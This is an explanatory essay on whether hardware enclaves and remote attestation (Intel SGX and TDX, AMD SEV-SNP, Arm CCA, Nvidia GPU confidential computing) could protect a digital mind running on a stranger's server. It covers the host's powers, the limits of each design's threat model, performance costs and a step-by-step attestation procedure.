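# Remote attestation and hardware enclaves for digital minds on untrusted machines

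## What a mind would need to know about a stranger's machine

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI system with interests of its own. The term does not assume that any current system is one. A digital mind running on someone else's computer would depend on the owner's good conduct, unless the hardware limited what the owner could do.

Two existing techniques aim to provide such a limit. A hardware enclave is a region of a computer that the processor shields from the machine's owner, even if the owner controls the operating system. Remote attestation lets a distant party check signed evidence of what software an enclave started with and on what kind of hardware. Businesses use the two together to process confidential data, such as health records, on rented servers. Engineers have built, sold and attacked enclaves with ordinary server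 software in mind, so nearly any conclusion about a digital mind is an inference from that record.

In *Intel SGX Explained* (2016), a long analysis of one of Intel's enclave designs, Costan and Devadas define secure remote computation as running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some assurance that the work stays private and correct. They judged the general problem unsolved. A mind that relied on a partial solution would have more to lose than a hospital protecting patient records, because its whole self would be at risk.

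### Ada and the other parties

Suppose a mind named Ada runs on a computer she controls. She has friends in another city, but the distance makes conversation with them slow, so she is considering sending a copy of herself to a rented server there. Ada could be an emulation or an AI system, since the problem is the same for both. The copy would start with all her memories and then diverge from her, and it would bear the consequences if she chose badly.

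The server belongs to the host, a company Ada knows little about beyond its prices. She has to treat the host as a possible attacker. Even if the company is honest, a bribed technician or a burglar in the machine room would have much the same powers, so she counts them as the host too.

The chip maker designed the server's processor and can vouch for it. Ada may also appoint a trustee, a person or organisation that examines the evidence on her behalf and perhaps keeps monitoring after the copy has left. A trustee matters most for a mind that cannot check the evidence itself. The copy would struggle to do so because everything it sees of the outside world comes through the host's machine.

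Computer security already has names for most of these parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued a general model of attestation in 2023, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The names line up with Ada's case roughly like this:

| In the example | Part | Costan and Devadas | Birkholz and colleagues |
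|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | decides whether to send the copy | data owner | relying party |
| The copy | runs on the server | private code and data | no separate role |
| The host | owns the server | infrastructure owner | no role of its own; its machine is the attester |
| The chip maker | vouches for the processor | manufacturer | endorser |
| The trustee | judges the evidence | no separate role | verifier |

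One party can fill several roles, so Ada may act as her own verifier. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation gives Ada evidence of the system's trustworthiness, but she still decides whether to trust it.

One of their examples resembles Ada's plan. A manufacturer stores an encrypted machine-learning model on its customers' devices and releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. Ada could likewise send an encrypted copy and have the trustee withhold the key until both were satisfied with the server's evidence.

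### What the host can do on an ordinary machine

Without an enclave, the host needs no special skill to access the copy. A running program consists of its code, its working data in memory and a few values inside the processor. The host's system software manages all of these and can save them to a file. Cloud companies do this routinely to back up a customer's virtual machine or move it to other hardware.

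For a mind, that file is another copy of itself. The host can search the file for memories or start it on other machines, even a thousand of them, and can edit it first. The host can also let the running copy live through a week, shut it down, and restart from a file saved before that week, so that the restarted copy has no memory of it.

Pausing the copy is even easier. Costan and Devadas describe how an operating system switches each processor between programs every few milliseconds, saving one program's state and loading another's. To pause the copy, the host just doesn't load it again. The copy would not notice a gap, because its next moment of computation follows directly on the last and the host supplies the clock. The host can also delete everything.

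Philosophers have drawn up much the same list without discussing the engineering. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg's 2014 warning that anyone with access to the system could erase, change or undetectably copy an emulation. It also quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who in 2015 imagined an operator directly adjusting a simulated being's psychological parameters or returning its world to a save point.

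Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from Nicholas Vrousalis, under which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something in order to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Ada is not very vulnerable to any host while she is still choosing among them, but once her copy arrives at one, only that company can give it the processor time it needs. An enclave would leave that dependence in place but weaken the third condition by limiting what the host is free to do.

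Sandberg suggested tamper-resistant hardware or encrypted simulation as possible protections, along with legal rights over the machine. Chomanski sees no reason to expect better of the people who design and enforce such protections, since they are the same sort of people as those who might abuse an emulation. For Ada, the objection is that an enclave moves her trust from the host to the chip maker. It does, but that may still be better for her, because the chip maker sells one design to many customers and has no particular hold over her, while the host has her copy in the building. However, there are few chip makers to choose from, and a mistake by one of them exposes all its customers at once.

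Chomanski's own remedy is competition between protection agencies. Emulations that earn money could hire an agency and leave it if it served them badly. Ada's trustee could be such an agency. The remedy fails for emulations of animals, which cannot sign contracts, so Chomanski would let other people sue on their behalf. Someone would also have to inspect a server's evidence for them, because they could not do it themselves.

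### Christiano's two demands

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the fullest early treatment of what a digital mind might do about untrusted machines, *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). At least one work preceded it, Dragonsphere Report's newsletter post *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), published six months earlier. Its writer professed only modest training in computing and got as far as a list of leads. Christiano starts from the fear that someone else could get a digital person's code and run many copies of it in horrible conditions, and he makes two demands on that person's behalf.

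A person running on a stranger's machine would need to know that two conditions hold. The first is control of their surroundings. Nobody else should be able to tamper with their mind or simulated body, and they should be able to shut out whatever the outside world sends and retreat to a private virtual home, or pause for as long as they like. The second is a single timeline, which means that nobody should be able to duplicate or rewind them without permission.

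The demand for a single timeline is at least as important as the other, and *Secure homes for digital people* explains why. Someone with a saved state of a mind can try a request on it in a billion different wordings, restoring the same state each time, until one gets the answer they want. A mind that is guarded in almost every situation still loses, because the attacker needs only one lapse and can build on it. The mind may also have given away a secret in a conversation that it no longer remembers. The attacker can do all this by running the mind faithfully, without reading or editing it.

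Christiano would meet the demand for control mainly with encrypted computation, a different approach from enclaves that needs no trusted chip but is far slower, by a factor of around ten billion for the strongest kind as of 2021. Encryption cannot secure the single timeline on classical computers, because whoever holds an encrypted program can always run it again from an earlier state. Something outside the program has to keep count, and the post's simplest proposal is a small tamper-resistant device that numbers and signs each input. Even a mind with unlimited patience for slow cryptography would therefore end up having to trust a piece of hardware, or a person, somewhere else. (The post also sketches a way out through quantum computers, to which Christiano gave at least 85 percent odds while conceding that it needed new ideas.)

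In the comments on *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano called it a "fun cryptography problem" and possible material for science fiction, "not meant to be Serious Business". The comments also describe keeping physical control of one's own hardware as "plan A", with trust expected to settle most cases where that fails. These remarks raise doubts about the remedy, but minds would still be exposed if they lived on other people's machines. The same discussion acknowledges that they probably would, crowding into efficient "cities" to talk with one another at a reasonable speed. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, a later essay, takes secure homes as its long-term goal and notes that attackers have broken many attempts at secure hardware.

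One commenter under the post raised a question close to Ada's. The commenter suggested locking a mind into a special chip that nobody could write to from outside, and letting others read the mind out only with its consent. The commenter then asked how the mind could verify that the new copy was going only to other secure hardware.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Ada cannot visit the server. She learns about it only through numbers sent over a network that the host may control, so she needs numbers that the host could not have made up.

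A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. Different files with equal hashes must exist, since there are more possible files than 256-bit numbers, but finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is infeasible. Ada can therefore compute H(copy) at home, keep the result, and later compare it with a hash from the server. If the hashes match, the files are identical, but if they differ, she can't tell from them whether the difference is trivial or serious.

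Anyone can compute a hash, so Ada also needs to know where one came from. For this she relies on a pair of keys that their owner generates together. The owner keeps the secret key *sk* private, and anyone may have the public key *pk*. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-chosen secret key from the public one. The owner uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if the signature fits both that message and that key. A related kind of key pair is used for encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the secret key.

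Ada still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. Suppose the chip maker has the keys *sk*<sub>M</sub> and *pk*<sub>M</sub>, and the server's chip has its own pair, *sk*<sub>C</sub> and *pk*<sub>C</sub>. The maker signs the statement "*pk*<sub>C</sub> belongs to a genuine chip of ours". When the chip loads a program into an enclave, it computes a hash *h* of it and signs *h* with *sk*<sub>C</sub>. Ada needs only *pk*<sub>M</sub> and the hash she expects, H(copy), in advance. She checks the maker's signature on the certificate, then the chip's signature on *h*, and then whether *h* = H(copy). This is a certificate chain, and real ones have more links. Christiano relies on the same arrangement, in which a manufacturer signs the public key of every device it builds.

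The host can load any program it likes into an enclave. Costan and Devadas explain that the customer protects herself by refusing to send her data to an enclave with the wrong hash.

If every check succeeds, Ada has good grounds to believe that someone holding the chip's secret key signed the hash she expected. She cannot establish by calculation whether the signer was the chip, whether the chip had loaded that file, or whether it will continue to keep the host out, because these depend on a physical object in another city.

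### The assurance as an argument

What Ada wants to conclude is that one unmodified copy of her, and only one, is running on the host's machine and will stay out of the host's reach. A valid attestation report, the signed statement that carries the hash, gets her there only with the help of six premises:

1. The measurement, which is the hash of what the chip loaded, picks out the mind that Ada means.
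2. The host cannot read the copy.
3. The host cannot alter the copy.
4. The report comes from the machine that will hold the copy.
5. The copy's current state is the one that runs, and it runs only once.
6. All this lasts as long as the copy does.

Each premise can be false even when the signatures are valid. The hash might cover the program that simulates a brain but not the data that makes the brain Ada's. The host might forward a genuine report from somebody else's well-protected server. The chip might be sound when Ada checks it but have a known flaw three years later, while the copy is still inside.

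The failures also differ in how far anyone can repair them. If the host interferes with the copy, moving the copy elsewhere may at least stop further harm. But once the host has read the entire copy, repairing the enclave doesn't help, because the host can run its own version on an ordinary machine without an enclave.

The list omits some things Ada might reasonably want. It does not oblige the host to keep the machine running or to connect the copy to anyone. Commenters under *Secure homes for digital people* objected that a mind that can only retreat from a hostile host is in solitary confinement, and that a host who can get no use out of it has no reason to preserve it. The reply there was that this is how the protection works, since a host with nothing to gain from a captive would not bother to take one. That is some comfort to Ada while she is still at home, but it may be less to the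 copy already on the host's machine. Another commenter noted that an attacker could train a model on a mind's conversations and use it to guess how the mind would behave if rewound. An enclave does not prevent this either, because the mind has to talk to someone.

Ada needs all six premises to hold, so moderate confidence in each is not enough. If she is 95 percent confident in each and they fail independently, her confidence that all six hold should be about 74 percent. It could be as low as 70 percent if no two ever fail together, or as high as 95 percent if they always fail together. Some of them can fail together. A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can sign the hash that Ada expects while running something else on a machine with no enclave. When she sends the copy there, the thief can read it, change it and start it any number of times.

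## How hardware enclaves shut out the machine's owner

Two of Ada's premises, that the host can neither read the copy nor alter it, depend on the design of the server's processor. The main enclave designs all protect the enclave's memory in two ways. Circuits in the processor check each attempt to access that memory and block attempts by other software. To protect data outside the processor, the processor also encrypts it on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, with a key that never leaves the chip.

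Neither the circuits' checks nor encryption is enough alone. A thief who probes the wires between processor and memory bypasses the checks, so only encryption protects the data. But encryption does not stop the hypervisor, the host software that starts, schedules and stops virtual machines, from moving ciphertext so that the copy reads the wrong page of memory.

The boundary runs around the chip to keep processing fast. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that data stays unencrypted in the processor's caches, the small, fast memories on the chip, because encrypting at every cache access would be unacceptably slow. Ada therefore has to trust everything inside the processor package, but not the memory modules, the disks, the network cards or any of the host's software.

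### SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA

Intel introduced SGX in 2015. An SGX enclave holds part of a single process. The programmer puts the sensitive code and data inside and leaves everything else outside, including the operating system. The enclave's pages sit in a reserved region of memory, and a table records each page's type and permissions (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023, *Intel TDX Demystified*). Software outside the enclave, however privileged, cannot read or write the region or the table.

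SGX has a small trusted computing base, the set of hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It consists of the processor, its microcode (low-level instructions that Intel supplies and updates), a few Intel-signed enclaves that help produce attestation reports, and the customer's own code. Intel has discontinued SGX on consumer processors but still offers it on server processors, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026).

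SGX would probably suit a mind poorly, since a mind would need storage, networking and many other services that an operating system normally provides. Newer designs put a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the enclave. Such an enclave is called a confidential virtual machine, and Ada could put her copy in one without dividing it.

Intel's version is TDX, which arrived with the fourth generation of its Xeon server processors. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but to manage a virtual machine's private memory it must call the TDX Module, an Intel-signed program that runs in a special processor mode. When the host creates a confidential virtual machine, the module has the processor generate a fresh encryption key and assigns it to that machine. The processor marks each 64-byte line of private memory with an ownership bit, and software outside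 the special mode that reads a marked line gets zeros. Whenever the hypervisor takes over, the module also saves the virtual machine's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, in encrypted memory.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists the TDX Module, the loaders that install it and the processor hardware in the trusted computing base. The SGX enclave that signs TDX's attestation reports belongs there too. Intel publishes the source code of the module and loaders, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers must still trust that the signed version matches the published one. Version 1.5 of the module added live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer. According to the assessment, the module must then protect the machine on both computers and during the move. If Ada allowed migration, her copy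 would depend on the firmware of every computer that could receive it.

AMD's first version, SEV, encrypted each virtual machine's memory under a separate key but left the registers readable whenever the hypervisor took over. SEV-ES encrypted the registers too. Neither version stopped the hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older copy, swapping two pages or making one page appear at two addresses, none of which requires decrypting anything. The current design, SEV-SNP, added protection against these attacks, beginning with the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, known as Milan.

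The addition is the Reverse Map Table. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4,096-byte page of physical memory, so it takes up about 0.4 percent of the total. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at what address that machine should see it, and whether the machine has accepted it. Suppose Ada's copy keeps a childhood memory at address A, which the hypervisor has placed in physical page X, and the host wants the copy to read page Y instead:

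1. The hypervisor assigns page Y to the virtual machine at address A. The processor instruction for doing so always marks the page as not yet accepted.
2. The hypervisor changes its own address tables so that A leads to Y.
3. The copy reads address A. The processor looks up the entry for Y and finds the right owner and the right address, but no acceptance. It stops the read and raises an exception.
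4. The operating system inside the virtual machine receives an exception for an address it accepted long ago. It should conclude that the hypervisor has interfered, and shut down.

The last step depends on software that Ada supplies. Asad and colleagues stress that the virtual machine must never accept the same address twice. If its operating system accepted the page again, the host could switch between X and Y at any time.

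The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates the encryption keys and signs the attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), a paper on the Milan generation, divides the firmware that a customer has to trust into four layers. One is the start-up code, which is fixed in the silicon. AMD can update the other three, which are a bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode.

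Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) divides memory into "worlds". Confidential virtual machines run in the Realm world, and the host's operating system and hypervisor run in the Normal world. The processor checks a table of which world each page of memory belongs to, and only the Monitor, a piece of firmware in the Root world, can change that table. Ada would have to trust the Monitor and the firmware that manages the realms. Because Arm designs processors for other companies to build, she would also have to trust both Arm and the chip's manufacturer. Sakurai wrote a verification tool for all four designs, but its CCA tests used a software emulation because there was no production CCA hardware in September 2026.

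### What the server designs gave up

Unlike the server designs, the consumer version of SGX guaranteed freshness, meaning that data read back from memory was the latest version written.

The processor used a tree of counters to detect when an attacker had restored old memory contents. Every 64-byte line of enclave memory had a counter that went up at each write. It also had a message authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute, covering the line's contents, address and counter. An attacker could still have restored an old line together with its old tag and counter, so each group of counters had its own tag, which depended on a counter one level up, and so on to a root. The processor kept the root on the chip, where an attacker who could overwrite anything in the memory modules could not restore its old value.

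The tree gets deeper as the amount of memory it protects increases, and each level can require another access to the memory modules. Early SGX processors reserved 128 megabytes for enclaves. With eight branches per node, protecting that much memory takes seven levels, and protecting a terabyte would take twelve. The counters and tags also took up about a quarter of the reserved region.

Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers, where enclaves can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and TDX and SEV-SNP do without one. They encrypt memory with AES-XTS or, on AMD's Milan processors, with its close relative AES-XEX. For a 16-byte block of data *P*, the ciphertext is

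*C* = E<sub>K</sub>(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where E<sub>K</sub> is the AES cipher with key *K*, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and *T* is a value that the processor derives from the block's physical address. Because of *T*, a block copied to a different address decrypts to nonsense. But nothing in the formula changes over time. Suppose the copy twice stores the answer to the same question in the same place (the ciphertext here is invented):

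```
Monday,  address 5000:  "yes"  →  8f21c4…
Tuesday, address 5000:  "yes"  →  8f21c4…
```

Someone who can see the ciphertext can tell, without the key, that the answer has not changed. If it becomes "no" on Wednesday, they can see that it changed. If they can also write to the memory modules, they can put Monday's ciphertext back, and the processor will read "yes" again, because that is a valid encryption for that address. Consumer SGX would have produced different ciphertext each day, because it included the counter in the encryption, and the tree would have exposed the substitution. Several of the attacks in later sections depend on this difference.

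The server designs have partial replacements for the tree. Intel's memory encryption can add an authentication code to each 64-byte line, as *TME-Box* (2024) describes. This catches most attempts to corrupt the line, but not an old line restored with its old code, because both were valid when the processor wrote them. Cheng and colleagues state that TDX does not defend against someone with physical access rolling memory back. AMD's Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from rolling memory back, but it records who owns a page, not what the page contains, so changing the contents at the memory module would leave the entry unchanged.

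AMD's current processors also offer ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext in memory. The ciphertext still travels over the wires to the memory modules, so the feature doesn't protect against a probe there. A full fix would require a new memory encryption engine. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one, noting that performance was part of the reason Intel discontinued consumer SGX.

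### What the makers do not promise

Each maker publishes a threat model that states which attackers its design is meant to stop. The attackers it excludes matter as much to Ada as the ones it covers.

None of these enclave designs guarantees availability, meaning that the program will keep running. The host controls the electricity, the memory and the schedule, and a processor cannot stop its owner from switching it off. The host can therefore still pause or end a copy of a digital mind, as it could on an ordinary machine. Recent AMD processors can give a virtual machine a clock that the hypervisor cannot skew, so a copy that the host had paused and resumed might at least be able to tell that it had been paused.

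The protection also excludes many side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing or cache use. The copy would share caches and other circuits with the host's software, and separating them completely would waste much of the processor. AMD has closed particular channels but does not claim to have closed them all. The hypervisor also decides when to interrupt the virtual machine and can time what happens between interruptions. If the virtual machine were running a mind, these timings might reveal when the mind is busy or idle, though nobody has tested this.

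TDX and SEV-SNP differ in which physical attacks they are meant to resist. According to Cheng and colleagues, Intel's threat model for TDX includes attackers who probe the wires and read the memory modules, and TDX relies on encryption to stop them. The model excludes fault attacks, such as power glitches that make a processor compute wrongly. According to Asad and colleagues, the threat model for SEV-SNP excludes more, leaving out probes and interposers on the memory bus as well as glitches and opening up the chip. They say such attacks require specialised equipment and possession of the running machine, and that defending against them takes a different and much more expensive kind of protection, which is generally left to whoever houses the machine.

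That reasoning suits a hospital renting from a large cloud company. The company employs many administrators who could misuse a hypervisor but far fewer people who could tamper with a running server unnoticed, and it would lose a lot of business if they did. But as Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, so the design relies on it to protect the hardware while guarding against it as the hypervisor's operator. Ada cannot separate her host's roles that way because she has counted the bribed technician and the burglar as part of the host, and a small company she knows little about may have no reputation to protect.

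In 2025 researchers demonstrated practical attacks with interposers, small circuits placed between a memory module and its slot. Asad and colleagues say these attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. That may be right legally, since AMD never promised to stop them, but they are also evidence that the threat model wasn't designed for a mind running in a stranger's building. The exclusion can change, though. AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for one physical attack, in which a tampered memory module makes two addresses lead to the same place, and reports in the attestation that it has done the check.

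The makers also do not vouch for the customer's software. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the copy's operating system over the network, the enclave will protect the compromised system just as it would a sound one.

### Enclaves on Nvidia accelerators

So far the copy has run on an ordinary processor, but a large mind would probably need accelerators. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which run many of the large AI models in use, have had an enclave mode since the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) analyzed this mode as far as they could from the outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

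A GPU enclave needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, running under TDX or SEV-SNP, to control the GPU, load its driver and send it work. Anyone who breaks into that virtual machine gains control of the GPU, so every weakness of the processor's enclave also affects the GPU.

At start-up, the driver inside the virtual machine agrees on secret keys with the GPU. A firewall then shuts the host out of a protected region of the GPU's memory and hides most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the register space of an H100 as an attacker might, 1,042 locations (0.02 percent) returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 7.94 percent when the protection was off. They could not say what these locations do, because Nvidia does not document them. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange encrypted code and data through a buffer that the host can see.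 Both count these messages, so the host cannot pass off an old one as new.

The GPU does not encrypt its own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit there as plaintext behind access controls, because the chip reads them constantly and encrypting every access would slow it far too much. The memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. Nvidia does not claim to stop attacks that open the package, which Gu and colleagues call technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip. Ada would rely on that difficulty for as long as her copy ran.

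She would also be trusting a second company. The GPU contains several small processors with their own firmware, most of it closed, so an outsider can check little of what they do. Gu and colleagues had to work out the processors' roles from patents and intercepted traffic, and found that a talk and the patents named different ones as responsible for attestation. They note that this discrepancy matters little for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

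Servers with several GPUs add another gap in what a tenant can verify. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a confidential virtual machine can use one, two, four or eight GPUs connected by a fast switch, but the host runs the software that controls the switch. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that the tenant could not tie that software or the switch's routing tables to its attestation evidence. The traffic between the GPUs is encrypted, so this gap does not expose the data to the host, but Ada could not verify how the parts of her copy were connected.

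### Would a mind fit?

If Ada is an AI system of roughly today's kind, it would probably fit in the memory of protected GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on four protected GPUs and one with 397 billion on eight. Each GPU had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight had about 1.46 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would fit, with room left for its working memory. The leading AI companies mostly keep the sizes of their best models secret, so it is unclear whether those models would fit on a single server.

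Brain emulations are another matter. The standard estimates come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that the Future of Humanity Institute published. It calculates what a human brain would need at different levels of detail, and describes its own figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and quite debatable. For comparison, the largest server that Yin and Wang tested had eight GPUs with about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them. In enclave mode each performed about 1.57 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. Dividing the roadmap's figures by these gives the number of such servers that an emulation would need:

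| What the emulation represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Servers needed for memory | Servers needed for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 22 | 1 |
| Single neurons and their connections | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 3,500 | 80 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 4,400 | 800,000 |
| Chemical activity within each neuron | 1,000,000 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 440,000 | 800 million |

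The speed column is optimistic, because these chips are less suited to simulating neurons than to matrix arithmetic. Nobody knows which row is right. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". It cites a simplified human-scale simulation that used 14,000 GPUs. The report's own estimates suggest that a human brain would need a very large cluster, but they leave out the lasting changes in connections that Ada would need to form new memories.

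Early SGX would have been far too small, since the amount in the second row would fill about 60 million of its 128-megabyte regions. Modern enclaves come much closer, but a human emulation would still have to be spread over thousands of them. Each would need its own attestation, and the links between servers would need protection too. Asad and Grunseid measured only a single server and warn that communication between servers is structurally harder under confidential computing. Yin and Wang likewise left larger clusters for future work, so neither team has tested the kind of enclave that a protected human brain emulation would need.

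The first emulated minds to fit comfortably into enclaves may be those of animals with small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a modern GPU could handle the brain of a fruit fly. The roadmap puts a mouse at about 0.1 percent of a human's synapses, which would reduce the second row to 8 terabytes, or four servers.

### How much slower it would run

Measurements from 2026 consistently show that the GPU itself loses almost no speed in enclave mode. Yin and Wang found matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The slowdown occurs when data moves between the GPU and the main processor, where transfers through a single channel fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews earlier studies of the previous generation of GPUs, one of which had already identified these transfers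 as an important source of overhead. A 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, also in that review, found lower throughput and slower switching between models.

Estimates of the total slowdown vary widely. Yin and Wang report that language models lost 13 to 27 percent of their throughput, while Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 1 to 3 percent. Much of the difference comes from software. Asad and Grunseid also measured losses of 30 to 40 percent when the software was not adapted to enclaves, or when the work consisted mainly of long inputs and short answers. Each command that the virtual machine sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, enclave mode made each step take 2.4 times as long, but bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4 percent. Yin and Wang recovered more than half of one loss by changing a single setting, and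 cut the loading time of a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Many of Yin and Wang's results come from single runs, so they are better evidence for these large effects than for exact percentages. Both teams work for confidential computing companies, but they used a sound method, running the same hardware with the protection on and off, and they also published unflattering results.

How much performance a mind would lose depends on how it uses the machine. An AI system that mostly produces long answers on one server might lose very little. One that kept learning might lose closer to the 10 to 13 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured for training on eight GPUs, all of which came from encrypted communication between the GPUs.

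An emulation has a tighter schedule. The roadmap assumes 10,000 time steps per second for a model of electrical activity, which leaves 100 microseconds per step if the emulation is to run in real time. The extra 12 microseconds per command would use up 12 percent of that time if the software sent each step as a separate command instead of sending many at once. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks for emulating mammals, and note that both have improved far more slowly than processing power. Encryption adds to the load on the links, so protection would probably slow Ada down more as an emulation than as an AI system.

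## How remote attestation works and who can do the checking

Remote attestation lets Ada check that a host's server has an enclave before she hands over anything the host could misuse. Without that check, the host could advertise an enclave, run her copy on an ordinary machine and read whatever it liked.

### From encrypted file to running copy

The host loads the first contents of an enclave, so it can read them. Ada therefore starts the enclave with a loader, a small program that contains no secrets, and sends her mind separately as an encrypted file. On an AMD server the transfer could go like this:

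1. Ada saves her state, encrypts it with a new key *K*, and sends the encrypted file and the loader to the host. She keeps *K*.
2. The host starts the loader in an enclave. As the loader goes in, the processor computes its measurement *h*.
3. The loader generates a key pair inside the enclave. The secret key *sk*<sub>E</sub> stays there, and the public key *pk*<sub>E</sub> can go to anyone.
4. Ada sends a nonce *n*, a long random number that she has never used before.
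5. The loader computes *d* = H(*n*, *pk*<sub>E</sub>) and passes it to the processor. The processor signs a report containing *h*, *d* and its firmware version *v*. The loader sends Ada the report and *pk*<sub>E</sub>.
6. Ada checks the certificates, the signature and the contents of the report.
7. If every check succeeds, Ada encrypts *K* with *pk*<sub>E</sub> and sends it. The loader recovers *K*, decrypts the file and starts the copy.

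Asad and colleagues describe how customers use the parts of this procedure for ordinary virtual machines. AMD's report is about a kilobyte long and has 64 bytes for data the customer chooses, which is enough for *d*. The loader sends *d* to the AMD Secure Processor over an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor cannot substitute another value.

In step 6, Ada starts from AMD's root public key. She should keep her own copy, because an attacker on the network could otherwise send her a false root key with a complete set of false certificates beneath it. She follows the certificates from the root key to the server's attestation key and checks them against AMD's list of revoked certificates.

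A valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD processor, but Ada still has to check its contents. The measurement must equal the hash she computed for her loader. The firmware version must be at least the minimum she set. Debug mode must be off, because it would let the host read the enclave's memory.

Finally, Ada computes H(*n*, *pk*<sub>E</sub>) herself and compares it with *d*. If *d* did not depend on the nonce, the host could send an old report from before it downgraded the server. If *d* did not depend on the public key, the host could send a genuine report along with a public key of its own, and Ada would encrypt *K* for the host.

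The order of the steps matters because, until step 7, the host has only a file it cannot decrypt and a loader that contains no secrets. If a check fails, Ada does not send *K* and loses only a little time. If she sent her mind before asking for the report, she would discover a problem only after the host had the copy.

Asad and colleagues list what the host can still do despite a careful check. The host can withhold the report, but then no transfer takes place. It can run the oldest firmware that Ada's minimum allows. If the loader has a flaw, the host might take control of it before step 5 and make it use a public key whose secret key the host knows. Every item in the report would still be correct, but *K* would go to the host. This is a good reason to keep the loader small, since a short program is easier to check for flaws.

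The host also keeps the encrypted file. If *K* leaks from the enclave or Ada's computer, the host can decrypt the copy as it was on the day of the transfer.

### The division of work in RFC 9334

RFC 9334, the general model of attestation by Birkholz and colleagues, divides the attester into a target environment and an attesting environment, which measures the target and signs the result. On Ada's server, the target environment is the loader's virtual machine and the attesting environment is the AMD Secure Processor. The two have to be isolated from each other, because otherwise a corrupted program could sign a favourable report about itself.

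Besides AMD's endorsement of the processor, the verifier needs a hash from a reference value provider to compare with the measurement. Ada can be that provider if she built the loader, but if she uses someone else's loader, she depends on that person for the right hash.

RFC 9334 also describes two sets of rules. The verifier applies one to the evidence, and it might require firmware version 3 or later. The relying party, Ada, applies the other to the verifier's conclusion. Even if a trustee tells her that the server passed every test, she may refuse because she considers the tests too weak for this kind of decision.

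The parties can exchange the evidence in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the trustee, gets back a signed result and shows it to any mind considering the server. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to Ada, who forwards it to the trustee and receives the result. Passports suit a host with many customers, but they can go out of date. Ada also can't learn from a passport which public key to use for *K*, unless the trustee has included the loader's key in it. The background check seems better for a single transfer with so much at stake.

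A mind that runs on many machines would also need a way to gather evidence from all of them. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router in which each part produces its own evidence, and one lead attester collects it all and sends it to the verifier. One server could do the same for an emulation that runs on thousands, giving Ada a single point of contact. She would still want evidence from every server, not just the lead server's assurance, because any one of them could expose part of the mind.

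### A different key for each firmware version

The report contains the firmware version, but a host that had broken into the Secure Processor might be able to sign a report with a false version. This happened with AMD's earlier enclaves. As Shen and Qin explain, each chip had one fixed attestation key, and the version was just a field in the report. An attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the key and sign reports that gave any version.

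AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines SEV-SNP's signing key as unique to each chip running a particular combination of firmware versions. To get the key's certificate, Ada sends AMD the chip's identifier and the version numbers. If the chip signed the report with the key for a different combination of versions, the signature will not match the certificate.

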